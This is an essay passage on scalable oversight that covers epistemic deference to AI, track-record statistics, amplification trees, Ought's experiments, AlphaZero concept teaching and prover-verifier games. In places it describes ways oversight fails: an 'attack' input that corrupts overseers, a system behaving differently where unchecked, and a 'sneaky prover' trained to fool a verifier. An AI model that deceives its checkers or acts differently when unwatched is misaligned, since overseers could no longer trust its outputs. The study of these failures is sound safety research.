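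Jäger's other objections concern what the authority may not know and what the follower loses:

- Authorities are not omniscient. Józef Bocheński, a philosopher who trained as a pilot, once calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, prescribed 5,500 feet and a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him, but nothing showed that the instructor had considered his reasons, which may have been good ones.
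- A person who replaces a good reason with "the authority believes it" has cut the belief off from something that properly supported it.
- Many authorities, such as teachers, don't want to be followed in this way. They want students to see where their own reasons went wrong, which improves the students' understanding.

Jennifer Lackey argues that someone who grew up among extremists will conscientiously judge that the extremists' leaders are likely to be right. If they then replace all their own reasons with the leaders' judgment, they have nothing left with which to correct the mistake. Jäger answers that such leaders are not authorities, because they are not better placed to know, but he concedes that this does not help the person who has picked the wrong one. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey extends her objection to newer versions of preemption that try to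 avoid the standard objections. An expert who exploits the people who trust him has most to gain if they set their own reasons aside. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, she concludes that neither always replacing one's reasons nor always adding to them is a good general policy. She prefers to treat experts as advisers. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a modified authority view against her.

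Even defenders of preemption have to deal with absurd answers. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. Thomas Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, imagines experts who predict a rain of millstones. He thinks a layperson can reject an authority for reasons that need no training in the subject, for example that other authorities disagree, that the expert has contradicted themselves, or that the claim conflicts with what another field has established. An overseer could use these reasons to reject an answer of 80 grams, but they would not help much against one of 188 mg.

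Keren has a further argument for preemption, based on trust. He says that trusting someone means seeing a reason not to take precautions against them. Parents who fill the house with hidden cameras don't trust the babysitter. Similarly, someone who keeps weighing their own evidence as a precaution doesn't fully trust the speaker. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so a person can take fewer precautions without giving them all up. An overseer has more reason to keep some, because taking precautions is their job. They can follow a system's answers closely without trusting it in Keren's sense.

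### Deferring to machines

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether these views carry over to AI. He thinks some systems already qualify as epistemic authorities, because an authority needs to be reliably better placed to know but doesn't need beliefs or an intention to inform anyone. But he argues that the standard objections to preemption are more serious for AI. A strong statistical record may lead users to assume that a system has considered everything they know. Systems may also shape what people see and read, which makes a corrupted environment harder to notice. And a user who drops their own reasons for a bare output gets no other reasons in return. Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt. This is true of many image classifiers, but language models often express doubt and write out their reasoning, though it may not reflect how they reached the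 answer.

He proposes that an AI's answer should carry great weight but remain one reason among others. In practice, the user defers by default and withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations. Applied to the dose, these are:

1. the question lies outside the area where someone has validated the system, for instance because the patient is a newborn and all the tests were on adults;
2. there is evidence of bias or repeated mistakes, such as a run of doses that were too high for elderly patients;
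3. a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
4. the overseer knows something the system plausibly did not consider, for example that the patient has just started a second drug that isn't in the records.

Lange thinks few current systems meet the requirements for this kind of authority, and that narrow medical imaging tools with careful clinical testing come closest. He also expects his rule to protect human skill, because a doctor who must watch for the four situations has to stay competent enough to recognize them. But the rule also depends on that competence. An overseer who is not a pharmacist may not realize that the second drug matters, and can't easily tell what an opaque system has considered. So the fourth condition is least helpful when the overseer knows little about the subject, which is when amplification is meant to be used. Overseers need less expertise to apply the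 first three, but they do need good information about how the system has performed.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that trust in medical AI depends on reliable results and does not require transparency. On that view, a system is like a thermometer. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, draws on a distinction between informants and mere sources of information. People check whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest. Yet they challenge chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, as they would with an informant. An overseer has reason to check both calibration and honesty, because a good average on past questions does not rule out something like the bad faith that Hardwig allowed laypeople to suspect in an expert.

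### What a track record shows

The usual evidence of reliability is a sample of past answers that someone has checked. Suppose a system is wrong on 1% of a certain set of questions, and an overseer draws 300 of them at random and checks each answer independently. The chance of finding no mistakes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it would be lower if the error rate were higher. An overseer who finds no mistakes in 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives the approximate limit when no mistakes are found, so 30 checks give about 10% and 3,000 give 0.1%. A single mistake among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

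This is good evidence, and it requires no understanding of how the system works. It also has limits:

- An error rate of 1% over 10,000 approved answers still means about 100 wrong ones, and the record does not identify them.
- A record on leaf questions does not transfer to whole trees. If an answer needs 50 leaves to be right and each is independently wrong 1% of the time, about 40% of the trees contain at least one mistake. The overseer has to test complete answers as well.
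- The person checking can share the system's mistakes. If both rely on the same faulty data sheet, their agreement shows nothing about the true dose.
- The sample may not match later use, either because the questions change or because a system behaves differently where nobody checks.

The last of these limits raises the harder problem of saying which questions are alike. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used a version of this problem against reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. They argue that a complete theory has to identify the process that produced a belief, but any belief comes from many processes at once, some broader than others. The answer "80 mg" can be described as an answer by this system, an answer about medicine, an answer about a dose, or an answer about a dose for someone with weak kidneys. The system may have a different error rate for each description. If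 the description fits only this patient today, the system is right either every time or never.

The choice of which checked questions to count can change the result a great deal. Suppose only 10 of the 300 concerned patients with weak kidneys. The system got all 10 right, but 10 perfect checks only support an upper limit of about 26% on its error rate. An overseer who counts all 300 may be quite sure of the 80 mg answer, while one who counts only the 10 has little evidence for it. The arithmetic doesn't determine which of them is right.

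In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Jack Lyons offers a general solution. He counts two cases as alike when the mind follows the same detailed procedure in both, with the same values for every psychological factor that affects it. He acknowledges that the resulting categories would look very different from everyday ones such as "seeing" or "guessing". For an AI system, this would mean grouping questions by the procedure the model uses, not by topic. A model might work out doses for some drugs and recall them for others, and its record on the first group would be little evidence of its reliability on the second. But an overseer would need to know quite a lot about what happens inside the model to group questions this way, and a track record was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

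If a hospital samples at random from the questions its doctors actually ask, it doesn't need to decide which ones are alike, because the limit applies to the whole stream of questions as long as that stream stays the same. This is enough if the hospital cares about its average, but not for the patient with weak kidneys, or if one rare type of mistake would be disastrous.

### The argument from medicine

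In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) defends relying on tested results. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and have long prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder although it is still uncertain how it works. He argues that doctors were justified because careful studies and experience showed that the drugs helped, and that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. He concludes that it is a mistake to demand explainable AI in medicine if doing so makes systems less accurate. Regulators should instead require evidence that a system performs well, and restrict it to the tasks it has been tested on.

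The history of heart drugs supports his distrust of plausible theories. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because these heartbeats predict sudden death. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared some of these drugs with a placebo, more patients died on the drugs. Doctors who understood the reasoning behind the treatment would have served their patients better by waiting for the trial.

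But that trial worked because researchers could count deaths. Earlier studies had counted irregular heartbeats, and by that measure the drugs worked. A trial needs an outcome that people can measure, that arrives soon enough to be useful and that they agree is the right one. Pain relief, survival and the level of a drug in a patient's blood all meet this standard. A new transit system does not, because its results come slowly, there is only one city to try it in, and its riders may disagree about what counts as success. London's argument gives no reason to defer to an AI system on such a question, because nobody can run the trial that would justify it. It also gives no reason to refuse if some other procedure can verify the individual answer.

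Even where trials are possible, doctors often use their knowledge of mechanisms to apply the results to patients the trials did not include. Suppose a trial shows that 200 mg of a drug works in patients with healthy kidneys. It does not directly show what dose to give someone whose kidneys work at 25% of normal, but a pharmacologist who knows that the kidneys remove 80% of the drug can work it out. Researchers could do without that knowledge by running a separate trial for every level of kidney function, but they would need another set of trials for every other way in which patients differ.

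## Who in a decomposition, if anyone, understands the answer

A pharmacologist who works out a dose for a patient outside the trial knows all the reasons for it. When an overseer gets the same dose from a decomposition tree, one helper supplies the 80% figure, another supplies the 25% figure, and a third does the arithmetic. All the reasons for the answer are somewhere in the tree, but it's possible that no one there understands the answer, or that someone other than the overseer does.

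### The leaves and the root

The leaves fail the what-if test. The copy that looked up the drug knows that the kidneys remove 80% of it. It may also know enough pharmacology to work out a dose, but nobody has told it about the patient. The copy that read the patient's records knows the 25% figure but may not know which drug the question is about. The third copy received only "0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25". It can work out that the result would be 0.6 if the last number were 0.5, without knowing that the numbers concern medicine.

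An overseer at the root who chose the subquestions and combined the replies understands the answer much better. They can say that the dose would be 120 mg if the kidneys worked at 50%, and why. But an overseer who instead follows a helper's advice on which questions to ask and how to combine the answers is like the person who has only memorised the formula and can't adapt it when the other routes of removal slow down.

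Even a root who chose the questions understands only the top layer of the tree. Suppose the 25% came from a helper who asked one copy for the patient's blood test and another how to read it in someone of that age. If the root is then asked what the dose would be for a much older patient with the same blood result, it needs the copy that interpreted the test, which can say that this result points to weaker kidneys in an older person, perhaps 15%. The root can turn 15% into a dose of 64 mg, but neither can answer the question alone. In a tree with ten levels, the same will be true of most questions about what happens near the bottom.

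The root may not be a person. Issawiki's *My understanding of how IDA works*, a page on a personal wiki, follows the rounds of amplification from the point of view of Hugh, the man in Christiano's thought experiment. After enough rounds, the assistants are better than Hugh at breaking up questions and make fewer mistakes about what he would approve of, so a team of them takes over, with an assistant at the root. They may still ask him about his preferences, such as whether he likes chocolate. The page concludes that even when Hugh "doesn't have a clue what is going on", the process can serve his interests and produce an AI that keeps up with its rivals.

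This is one reader's interpretation, and Issawiki lists several points that remain confusing. But the interpretation fits Christiano and colleagues' expectation that the human's role will shrink.

### How much an overseer may see

How well a person in the tree can understand an answer also depends on how much of the question they see. The AI safety researcher William Saunders noticed that people discussing amplification had two different overseers in mind. A high-bandwidth overseer gets between 15 minutes and a day with a task, reads as much of it as they have time for, and can look at whatever their helpers send back. A low-bandwidth overseer can respond only to messages from a limited set. They can pass longer material on to other copies, but they may not open it.

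Christiano proposed the restriction because some argument, threat or trick might persuade an otherwise honest overseer to work against the people they are meant to help. Christiano calls such an input an attack. Adding more copies of the same person doesn't protect against attacks, since an argument that persuades one copy will persuade every copy who reads it. The copies in a large tree together also see far more material than one person would, and the first copy to be corrupted can write messages that corrupt others.

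He proposes keeping every message simpler than the simplest attack. If the tree can split any complicated input into pieces that simple, no single member sees enough to be corrupted, and an attacker has to find an input that works on the whole group. That group can then serve as one member of a larger group that is even harder to attack.

Christiano guessed that people could safely rely on a set of about 10⁸ possible messages and that 10³⁰ would probably be unsafe, but he didn't know at what size in between a set would become unsafe. The lower figure is about as many as a team could test. A person who writes a query every thirty seconds writes about 200,000 in a working year, so a team of ten writes 2 million. Christiano thought people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a year of the team's work might be equivalent to 20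 million to 2 billion random queries.

Saunders converted these sizes into words: the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English, which is fairly predictable, or to 2 to 7 words if any of 10,000 words could come next. He pointed out that if the number of possible messages is limited, somebody could put each one to the overseer in advance, record the replies in a lookup table and use the table in the overseer's place. For 10⁸ messages at thirty seconds each, this would take about 400 years of full-time work, which a large organisation could manage. A tree of these tables can do anything that a tree of low-bandwidth overseers can, as long as each reply depends only on the message and not on what the overseer remembers. So people who doubt that lookup tables could design a transit system should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

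A lookup table cannot pass the what-if test, because the test includes only new cases and the table already contains every message it can receive. It has one reply for kidney function at 25% and another for 50%, with nothing to connect them. A person in the table's position may still understand something, and whoever filled in the table may have understood every entry. But since the table does the job equally well, whatever else the person in its position understands has no effect on the answer.

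The argument depends on the table being small. The number of possible inputs is finite even for a person who reads for a whole day, but a single 500-word page allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Nobody could write down a reply to each, so a high-bandwidth overseer has to think about cases that nobody has prepared for.

With the drug dose, a high-bandwidth overseer could read the patient's records and the drug's data sheet, receive the 80% and the 25% with reasons, and pass the what-if test. They might also notice, without having asked, that the patient started a second drug last week. Low-bandwidth overseers would handle the same question in small steps:

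1. One copy sees "Find this patient's dose" and replies with two subquestions, about the drug and about the kidneys.
2. A copy that sees "What share of this drug do the kidneys remove?" replies "Search the data sheet", and further copies go through the sheet in pieces.
3. Other copies go through the patient's records in the same way.
4. A copy that sees "Kidneys remove 80%, work at 25%. What fraction of the usual dose?" replies "40%".
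5. A last copy sees "40% of 200 mg" and replies "80 mg".

The patient gets the same 80 mg. The copy in the fourth step comes closest to understanding the dose, since both reasons for it fit into its message, and a person in its place who worked out the 40% could also say what would happen at 50%. But nobody reads all the records together. The second drug comes up only if one of the replies prepared in advance includes a question about other drugs.

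Christiano acknowledged that some abilities are lost in this kind of decomposition. If nobody in the tree reads the whole of a French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the overseers may know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. He thought this might be acceptable if the system learned to use outside help, such as human translators, safely. Saunders concluded that such a system would no longer learn to reason by watching people. People would first have to work out explicitly how to reason about a subject, and the system would learn from those steps. Whoever prepared the steps would then have most of the understanding, and would need to know beforehand that a second drug can matter.

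### Whether the tree as a whole understands

The tree as a whole may understand the answer even if no single member does. Philosophers have argued about a similar claim since 1980, when John Searle imagined being locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him notes in Chinese. He can't read them, but the rules tell him which characters to send back, and his replies pass for a native speaker's. Searle argued that he would be doing everything a computer running a program does without understanding a word of Chinese, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

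One common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that he is only part of the system, and that he, the rulebook and the characters together understand Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that he would then have a second set of abilities in his head, which he can't use when he thinks in English.

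Low-bandwidth overseers are in much the same position as Searle, except that they can read their messages. They cannot see the larger question that the messages serve. Searle, however, was asking whether symbols mean anything to the system that handles them, which the what-if test does not address. The test checks only whether someone can work out how an answer would change. The tree does well by that standard, because it will answer 120 mg if somebody runs it again with kidney function at 50%. The rule against asking the system again stops an overseer from borrowing the system's abilities, so it doesn't apply when judging whether the system itself understands.

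Like Hills, Delarivière (2020) ties understanding to abilities, arguing in *Collective Understanding* that nobody can look into another person's mind. On this view, a group could understand something if treating it as a single thinker with beliefs and aims explains its behaviour better than looking at its members does.

Delarivière compares two groups that do equally well on an exam. In the Composite Class, each member of a randomly chosen class adds their own answers to a single exam paper. The result is a patchwork, and it makes no sense to ask what the class thinks. On the Expert Planet, each inhabitant does the job of one neuron in an expert's brain, and together they control an enormous hand that writes the exam. Delarivière holds that anyone who credits the expert with understanding should credit the planet too, or say what the relevant difference is. The planet example adapts one by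 Ned Block, who thought it absurd that a whole nation organised like a brain could have a mind. Delarivière replies that the strangeness of the scenario may be what puts people off.

The small dose tree falls between these cases. Its parts fit together, unlike the Composite Class's answers, but anyone can explain the result by saying which helper supplied which number, so treating the tree as a thinker adds little. Nobody could follow the individual contributions in a tree of a billion person-days, so Delarivière's criterion would favour crediting the whole tree with understanding. Oddly, under this criterion, the harder a tree is for people to follow, the stronger the case that it understands.

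Boyd (2019), in *Group Understanding*, is more cautious. The simplest account of group understanding is that a group understands when most of its members do. This would rule out the dose tree at once, since at most one or two of its members understand why the dose is 80 mg. But Boyd finds two faults with the account:

- Two historians may each understand part of why Rome fell, one pointing to invasions and the other to corruption. If each rejects the other's explanation, the pair can't give a consistent account, although both members have some understanding.
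- The result can depend on how one counts. Suppose one helper believes that the dose is low because the kidneys remove most of the drug, a second believes it is low because this patient's kidneys are weak, and a third believes both. Each reason has a majority of two to one, but only one helper in three holds the full explanation.

The alternative is that a group can understand something even if its members don't. One reason to believe this is that groups do things none of their members could do alone. Boyd cites the USS Palau, which anchored safely after a serious malfunction, although nobody aboard had all the knowledge this took. But it is hard to say what it would mean for a group to grasp how reasons support a conclusion when no member does. Boyd proposes that a group's grasp consists in the way its members depend on one another.

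This suits a decomposition tree, where every answer depends on the answers below it. But a tree in which a leaf reports 8% instead of 80% has the same pattern of dependence, and it produces 188 mg. So dependence between members can be at most part of what understanding requires, and the tree must also get the facts right.

Whether the tree understands the dose matters less for the overseer than one might expect. Even if it does, the overseer is like a patient who can ask an excellent pharmacist what-if questions and get good answers, and such a patient often doesn't understand the prescription.

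### Experiments with people who saw only fragments

The claim that the tree understands also assumes that it produces right answers, including to new questions. Around 2020, researchers began to test whether people who each see only a fragment can produce such answers. One group was Ought, a non-profit that studied how to delegate open-ended questions. It first had participants split up tasks and do the parts, but found that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree. It then had them judge answers instead, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

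Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a set-up in which a judge had to say what a music critic thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, about a hundred words, and so never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it proposed different answers, and one of them was trying to trick the judge. Neither expert could fake a quotation. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who chose between two expert answers in the same way, until some judge was willing to decide without asking more questions.

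Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, and never reached a verdict. Practice did not produce good strategies for splitting questions, though Ought had hoped it would. One strategy, which Ought credits to Christiano and Saunders, was to ask the experts what procedure to use for choosing between their answers, then carry it out. A judge who succeeded this way would have picked the right answer without knowing why the procedure works, like the overseer who takes both the questions and the formula from a helper.

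The next experiment replaced the questioning with fixed arguments. In Ought (2020), an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small tree of subclaims and quotations to support it, and another expert added quotations against each step. At least four people judged each step, ideally without having seen the other steps. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step in its tree seemed valid.

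Without any evidence, participants guessed right on 20 of 51 claims, no better than chance. For 49 of the claims, Ought had enough judgments of every step to score the full trees. At the best settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data, the procedure accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. These settings roughly amount to accepting a step if even its most sceptical judge gave it a better than 23% chance of being right. The procedure was right 69% of the time, whereas rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. With two other ways of pooling the judgments, accuracy was 59% and 55%. Trees with subclaims were not clearly better than trees with only one step.

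Ought concluded that the method could tell some good arguments from bad ones but was brittle, because people disagreed widely about the same step. There were other flaws. Its own employees wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees. The mistakes are more informative than the averages, since many came from things that no single fragment showed:

- One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were older, for instance because one had graduated from college, but no short quotation made this clear.
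- Another claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims said that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. In fact the reviewer cared about its artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the opposing expert could not point it out, because no quotation from a review shows that something is absent from it.
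- Some true claims failed because the evidence was the effect of a whole paragraph. One review described a decent woman's series of small humiliations in a way that made the film sound good, though no single sentence said so.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI team that included Christiano tried a larger version with AI helpers. They cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on up to a single summary of the book. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing between pairs of them. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which above the lowest level was itself made up of summaries. Getting the same feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost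 more than 50 times as much per item.

Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular new books and rate summaries of it from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that human-written summaries sometimes received. On average, the model did significantly worse than people. Wu and colleagues concluded that decomposition with human feedback can be a practical way to supervise difficult work on long texts. But summaries of whole books scored lower than the steps that led to them, which the researchers attribute to accumulated mistakes.

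The judges could not detect some of those mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance, but the model was given only that passage and wrote that he wanted to marry her. Someone comparing the summary with the passage could easily approve it, and the person judging the next level up would have no reason to doubt the marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worry that summaries could miss a slow build-up of love or resentment, because each hint is too small for a chapter summary even though the feeling is a main theme of the book. They considered letting judges consult the original text, but this would have complicated the work, and the models of the time could not read much text at once.

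Current models can take in a whole novel, so its length no longer forces anyone to split it. The mistakes matter more for questions too large for any one reader, and for schemes that keep messages short for security. In both experiments, people could do their own step well and still pass on a wrong answer, because the information that would have corrected it was spread across pieces that nobody saw together. Both also left a record, and Wu and colleagues note that a person who doubts an isolated fact in a summary can trace it down the tree to the original passage.

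### What distillation leaves

Distillation removes that record, because the new model learns only from questions and final answers. Wu and colleagues did not try distillation, because a single model that summarized a whole book directly would have needed to read far more text at once and would have saved little computation.

The distilled model may still be the strongest candidate for understanding in the scheme, because it is a single system that has learned from many patients. If it can give the right dose for a patient with 50% kidney function, or for a drug that was not in its training data, it has abilities that no leaf had. On Delarivière's account, these abilities count towards understanding whether or not the model can state a reason.

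But the answers it learned from may not determine what it has learned. Suppose that only kidney function varied in the training examples for this drug. One model might learn that the dose rises in a straight line from 40 mg with no kidney function to 200 mg with healthy kidneys. Another might learn that patients need the 40 mg because other organs remove a fifth of the drug. Both give 80 mg at 25% kidney function and 120 mg at 50%, and no test on patients like those in the training data will tell them apart. But for a patient with 25% kidney function whose other routes of removal have slowed by half, the first model still answers 80 mg, while the second answers 60 mg.

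An overseer who wants reasons can rebuild a tree by asking the distilled model subquestions, such as what share of the drug the kidneys remove, and combining the replies as before. If the result is 80 mg, the overseer has some evidence that the model's answer was right, and reasons they can use for the next patient. But the new tree doesn't show how the model reached its answer. A model might give the kidneys' share as 80%, since that figure is in the data sheet, and still give the wrong dose to a patient whose other organs were failing.

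## Whether an explanation can give the overseer understanding

Suppose the tree returns its reasons along with its answer. The overseer then has the 80% and 25% figures as well as the 80 mg dose, and a pharmacist would give the same reasons. After reading them, the overseer may understand the dose, or may only have two more facts to take on trust. Philosophers disagree about whether people can pass on understanding by telling someone something, and researchers have begun to measure what people learn from AI systems that outperform them at a task.

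### Passing on understanding by telling

People pass on knowledge easily. Someone who hears from a reliable friend that the next train arrives at 4:15 knows when it arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the doubt that understanding passes from speaker to hearer in this way to Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, who argued in 1980 that it normally does not. Even when a teacher who understands Type II diabetes explains it clearly, some students will not see how the parts fit together.

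Zagzebski agrees because she thinks each person has to grasp first-hand how one thing depends on another. A student can adopt a teacher's belief but not the teacher's grasp. Hills reaches the same conclusion because she thinks understanding is a set of abilities, and abilities, such as swimming, are hard or impossible to pass on in words. On her account, an explanation of the 80 mg dose might let the overseer follow the reasoning and repeat it, but it would not by itself enable them to work out the dose for the next patient.

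In Grimm's counterexample, one person asks another why they are late for a meeting, and the other says "traffic". The first person now understands why the other is late, and seems to have learned it as directly as they would learn the time of a train.

Boyd objects that Zagzebski's reason, that each person must do their own grasping, doesn't show that understanding can't be passed on. Nobody can believe something on another person's behalf either, yet people pass on knowledge all the time. This reply answers the argument from first-handedness but not Burnyeat's observation. A hearer only has to accept the speaker's word to learn the train time, but accepting a teacher's word about diabetes doesn't give a student a grasp of how it works.

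Hu makes the more modest claim that knowing a cause involves at least a low degree of understanding, so anyone who passes on knowledge of a cause passes on that much. Elgin's example of a second grader, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports a similar view. The child believes that human beings descended from apes, which is not strictly true, but has a better grasp of evolution than a child who thinks humans did not evolve. An overseer who has heard only that the dose is low "because the kidneys are weak" has about this level of understanding.

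### What the hearer must already have

The word "traffic" explains so much because the hearer already knows that crowded roads are slow and that the speaker came by car. Someone who had never seen a road would learn nothing from it. Grimm concludes that telling can pass on understanding if the hearer has the right "conceptual scaffolding", and Boyd and Federica Malfatti defend similar views.

This condition brings the two sides close together. Hills can accept that the hearer understands why the speaker is late, and say that they already had the ability to reason about traffic and lacked only a fact. Grimm can accept that the same word would be useless to a hearer without that ability. They may still disagree about whether to call this passing on understanding, but the overseer's problem is the same either way, which is to find out what an explanation takes for granted. The explanation of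 the dose takes at least two ideas for granted:

- The average level of a drug holds steady when the patient takes in as much as the body removes, so slower removal calls for a smaller dose. An overseer who doesn't know this might think that weak kidneys need more medicine.
- The routes of removal add up, so the other organs go on removing their 20% when the kidneys fail. An overseer who misses this will be tempted by the rival answer of 50 mg.

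An overseer who has both ideas and can handle percentages will understand the dose on reading the explanation, much as the hearer understood "traffic". One who lacks them might get them from a picture of a bath with the tap running and two drains open. The larger drain normally carries 80% of the water but is three-quarters blocked, so the tap has to run at 40% of its usual flow to keep the water at the same level. If the smaller drain then becomes half blocked, the tap has to go down to 30%, which for the patient means 60 mg. The overseer has used what they already knew about baths to work out a case that was not in the explanation.

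When an explanation doesn't work, the overseer can ask for more. Pritchard imagines someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides, and he expects her to keep asking questions until she sees how the cause produces the effect. A decomposition tree suits this well because the overseer can put each unfamiliar idea to another helper. But each reply relies on further ideas, and the overseer has to keep asking until the replies reach something they already know. That may take a few minutes for the dose and years for general relativity, and amplification is meant for questions far from what the overseer knows. A commenter doubted that the helpers in HCH could learn calculus in a day, and the same doubt applies to the person at the root.

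Simplifying the explanation makes it easier to understand. Zagzebski's example is the rule that objects falling towards the Earth in a vacuum speed up by 32 feet per second every second. The rule ignores the pull of everything except the Earth, so it is not strictly true, but she thinks that for most purposes people understand falling better by believing it than by struggling with the full truth. An overseer who gets a simplified explanation may likewise handle ordinary cases well, but can't tell from the explanation alone where it stops being accurate.

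### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The system may sometimes use concepts that no person has, leaving no familiar ideas to explain them with. Chess offers a way to test this. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be detected in its neural network, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

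They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to choosing a move. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through many possible lines of play. The researchers compared the line it preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for the simplest direction *v* on which the preferred line scored at least as high at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

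z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, respectively. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, makes most of those entries zero.

This produced many candidates. The researchers tested each one by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether this student chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games did.

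The grandmasters first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated three or four of the remaining concepts, with four positions for each. Then they studied the same positions alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally they tried new positions. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
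| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, since a simple calculation from these gains and losses gives at least 0.3, but the gain would still be more than twice the larger standard error.

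In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which lets White later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. After studying examples of this concept, the grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

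The last stage was close to a what-if test, since the positions were new and the grandmasters could not consult AlphaZero. But it measured only whether their move matched AlphaZero's, and a player can find the right move for the wrong reason. Schut and colleagues had trouble putting the concepts into words and warned that their descriptions might be incomplete. Whether the grandmasters understood the concepts therefore depends partly on whether a person can understand something they can't explain. Grimm thinks this is possible, whereas Zagzebski ties understanding to being able to give one's reasons.

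The experiment was also very small, which is why its authors call it a proof of concept. Each grandmaster worked on different concepts, no comparison group studied unrelated positions, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, although players at this level do that anyway.

These learners were also about the best prepared in the world. Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected only experts at the edge of human knowledge could learn such concepts, and they expect other people to need a different method. An ordinary overseer would have much less to build on. The researchers suggest letting learners try their own moves against AlphaZero, so that its responses show them why their ideas fail.

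### Solutions that people can check

The grandmasters had to work out AlphaZero's ideas from examples. A language model can write out its reasoning, but people may not be able to follow it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and ended up largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They reliably told correct solutions from incorrect ones before the model was trained this way, but were slower and made more mistakes afterwards.

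Kirchner and colleagues then tried a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. It is rewarded for solutions that convince the verifier, which must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The researchers then train a new verifier on a mixture that includes these solutions and repeat the game.

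The game is meant to have two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier always accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Real models can only approximate both.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those of the untrained prover, which solved far fewer problems. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. The sneaky prover's errors became fewer and subtler, such as a single sentence translated into the wrong equation. Contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds, although this comparison came from a pilot study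 with design flaws.

The game worked when the verifier was between about 60 and 1,000 times smaller than the prover, measured by the computation used. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspected that checking may be impossible when the verifier is too weak. If the same is true of people, legibility training will stop helping them at some point as systems improve.

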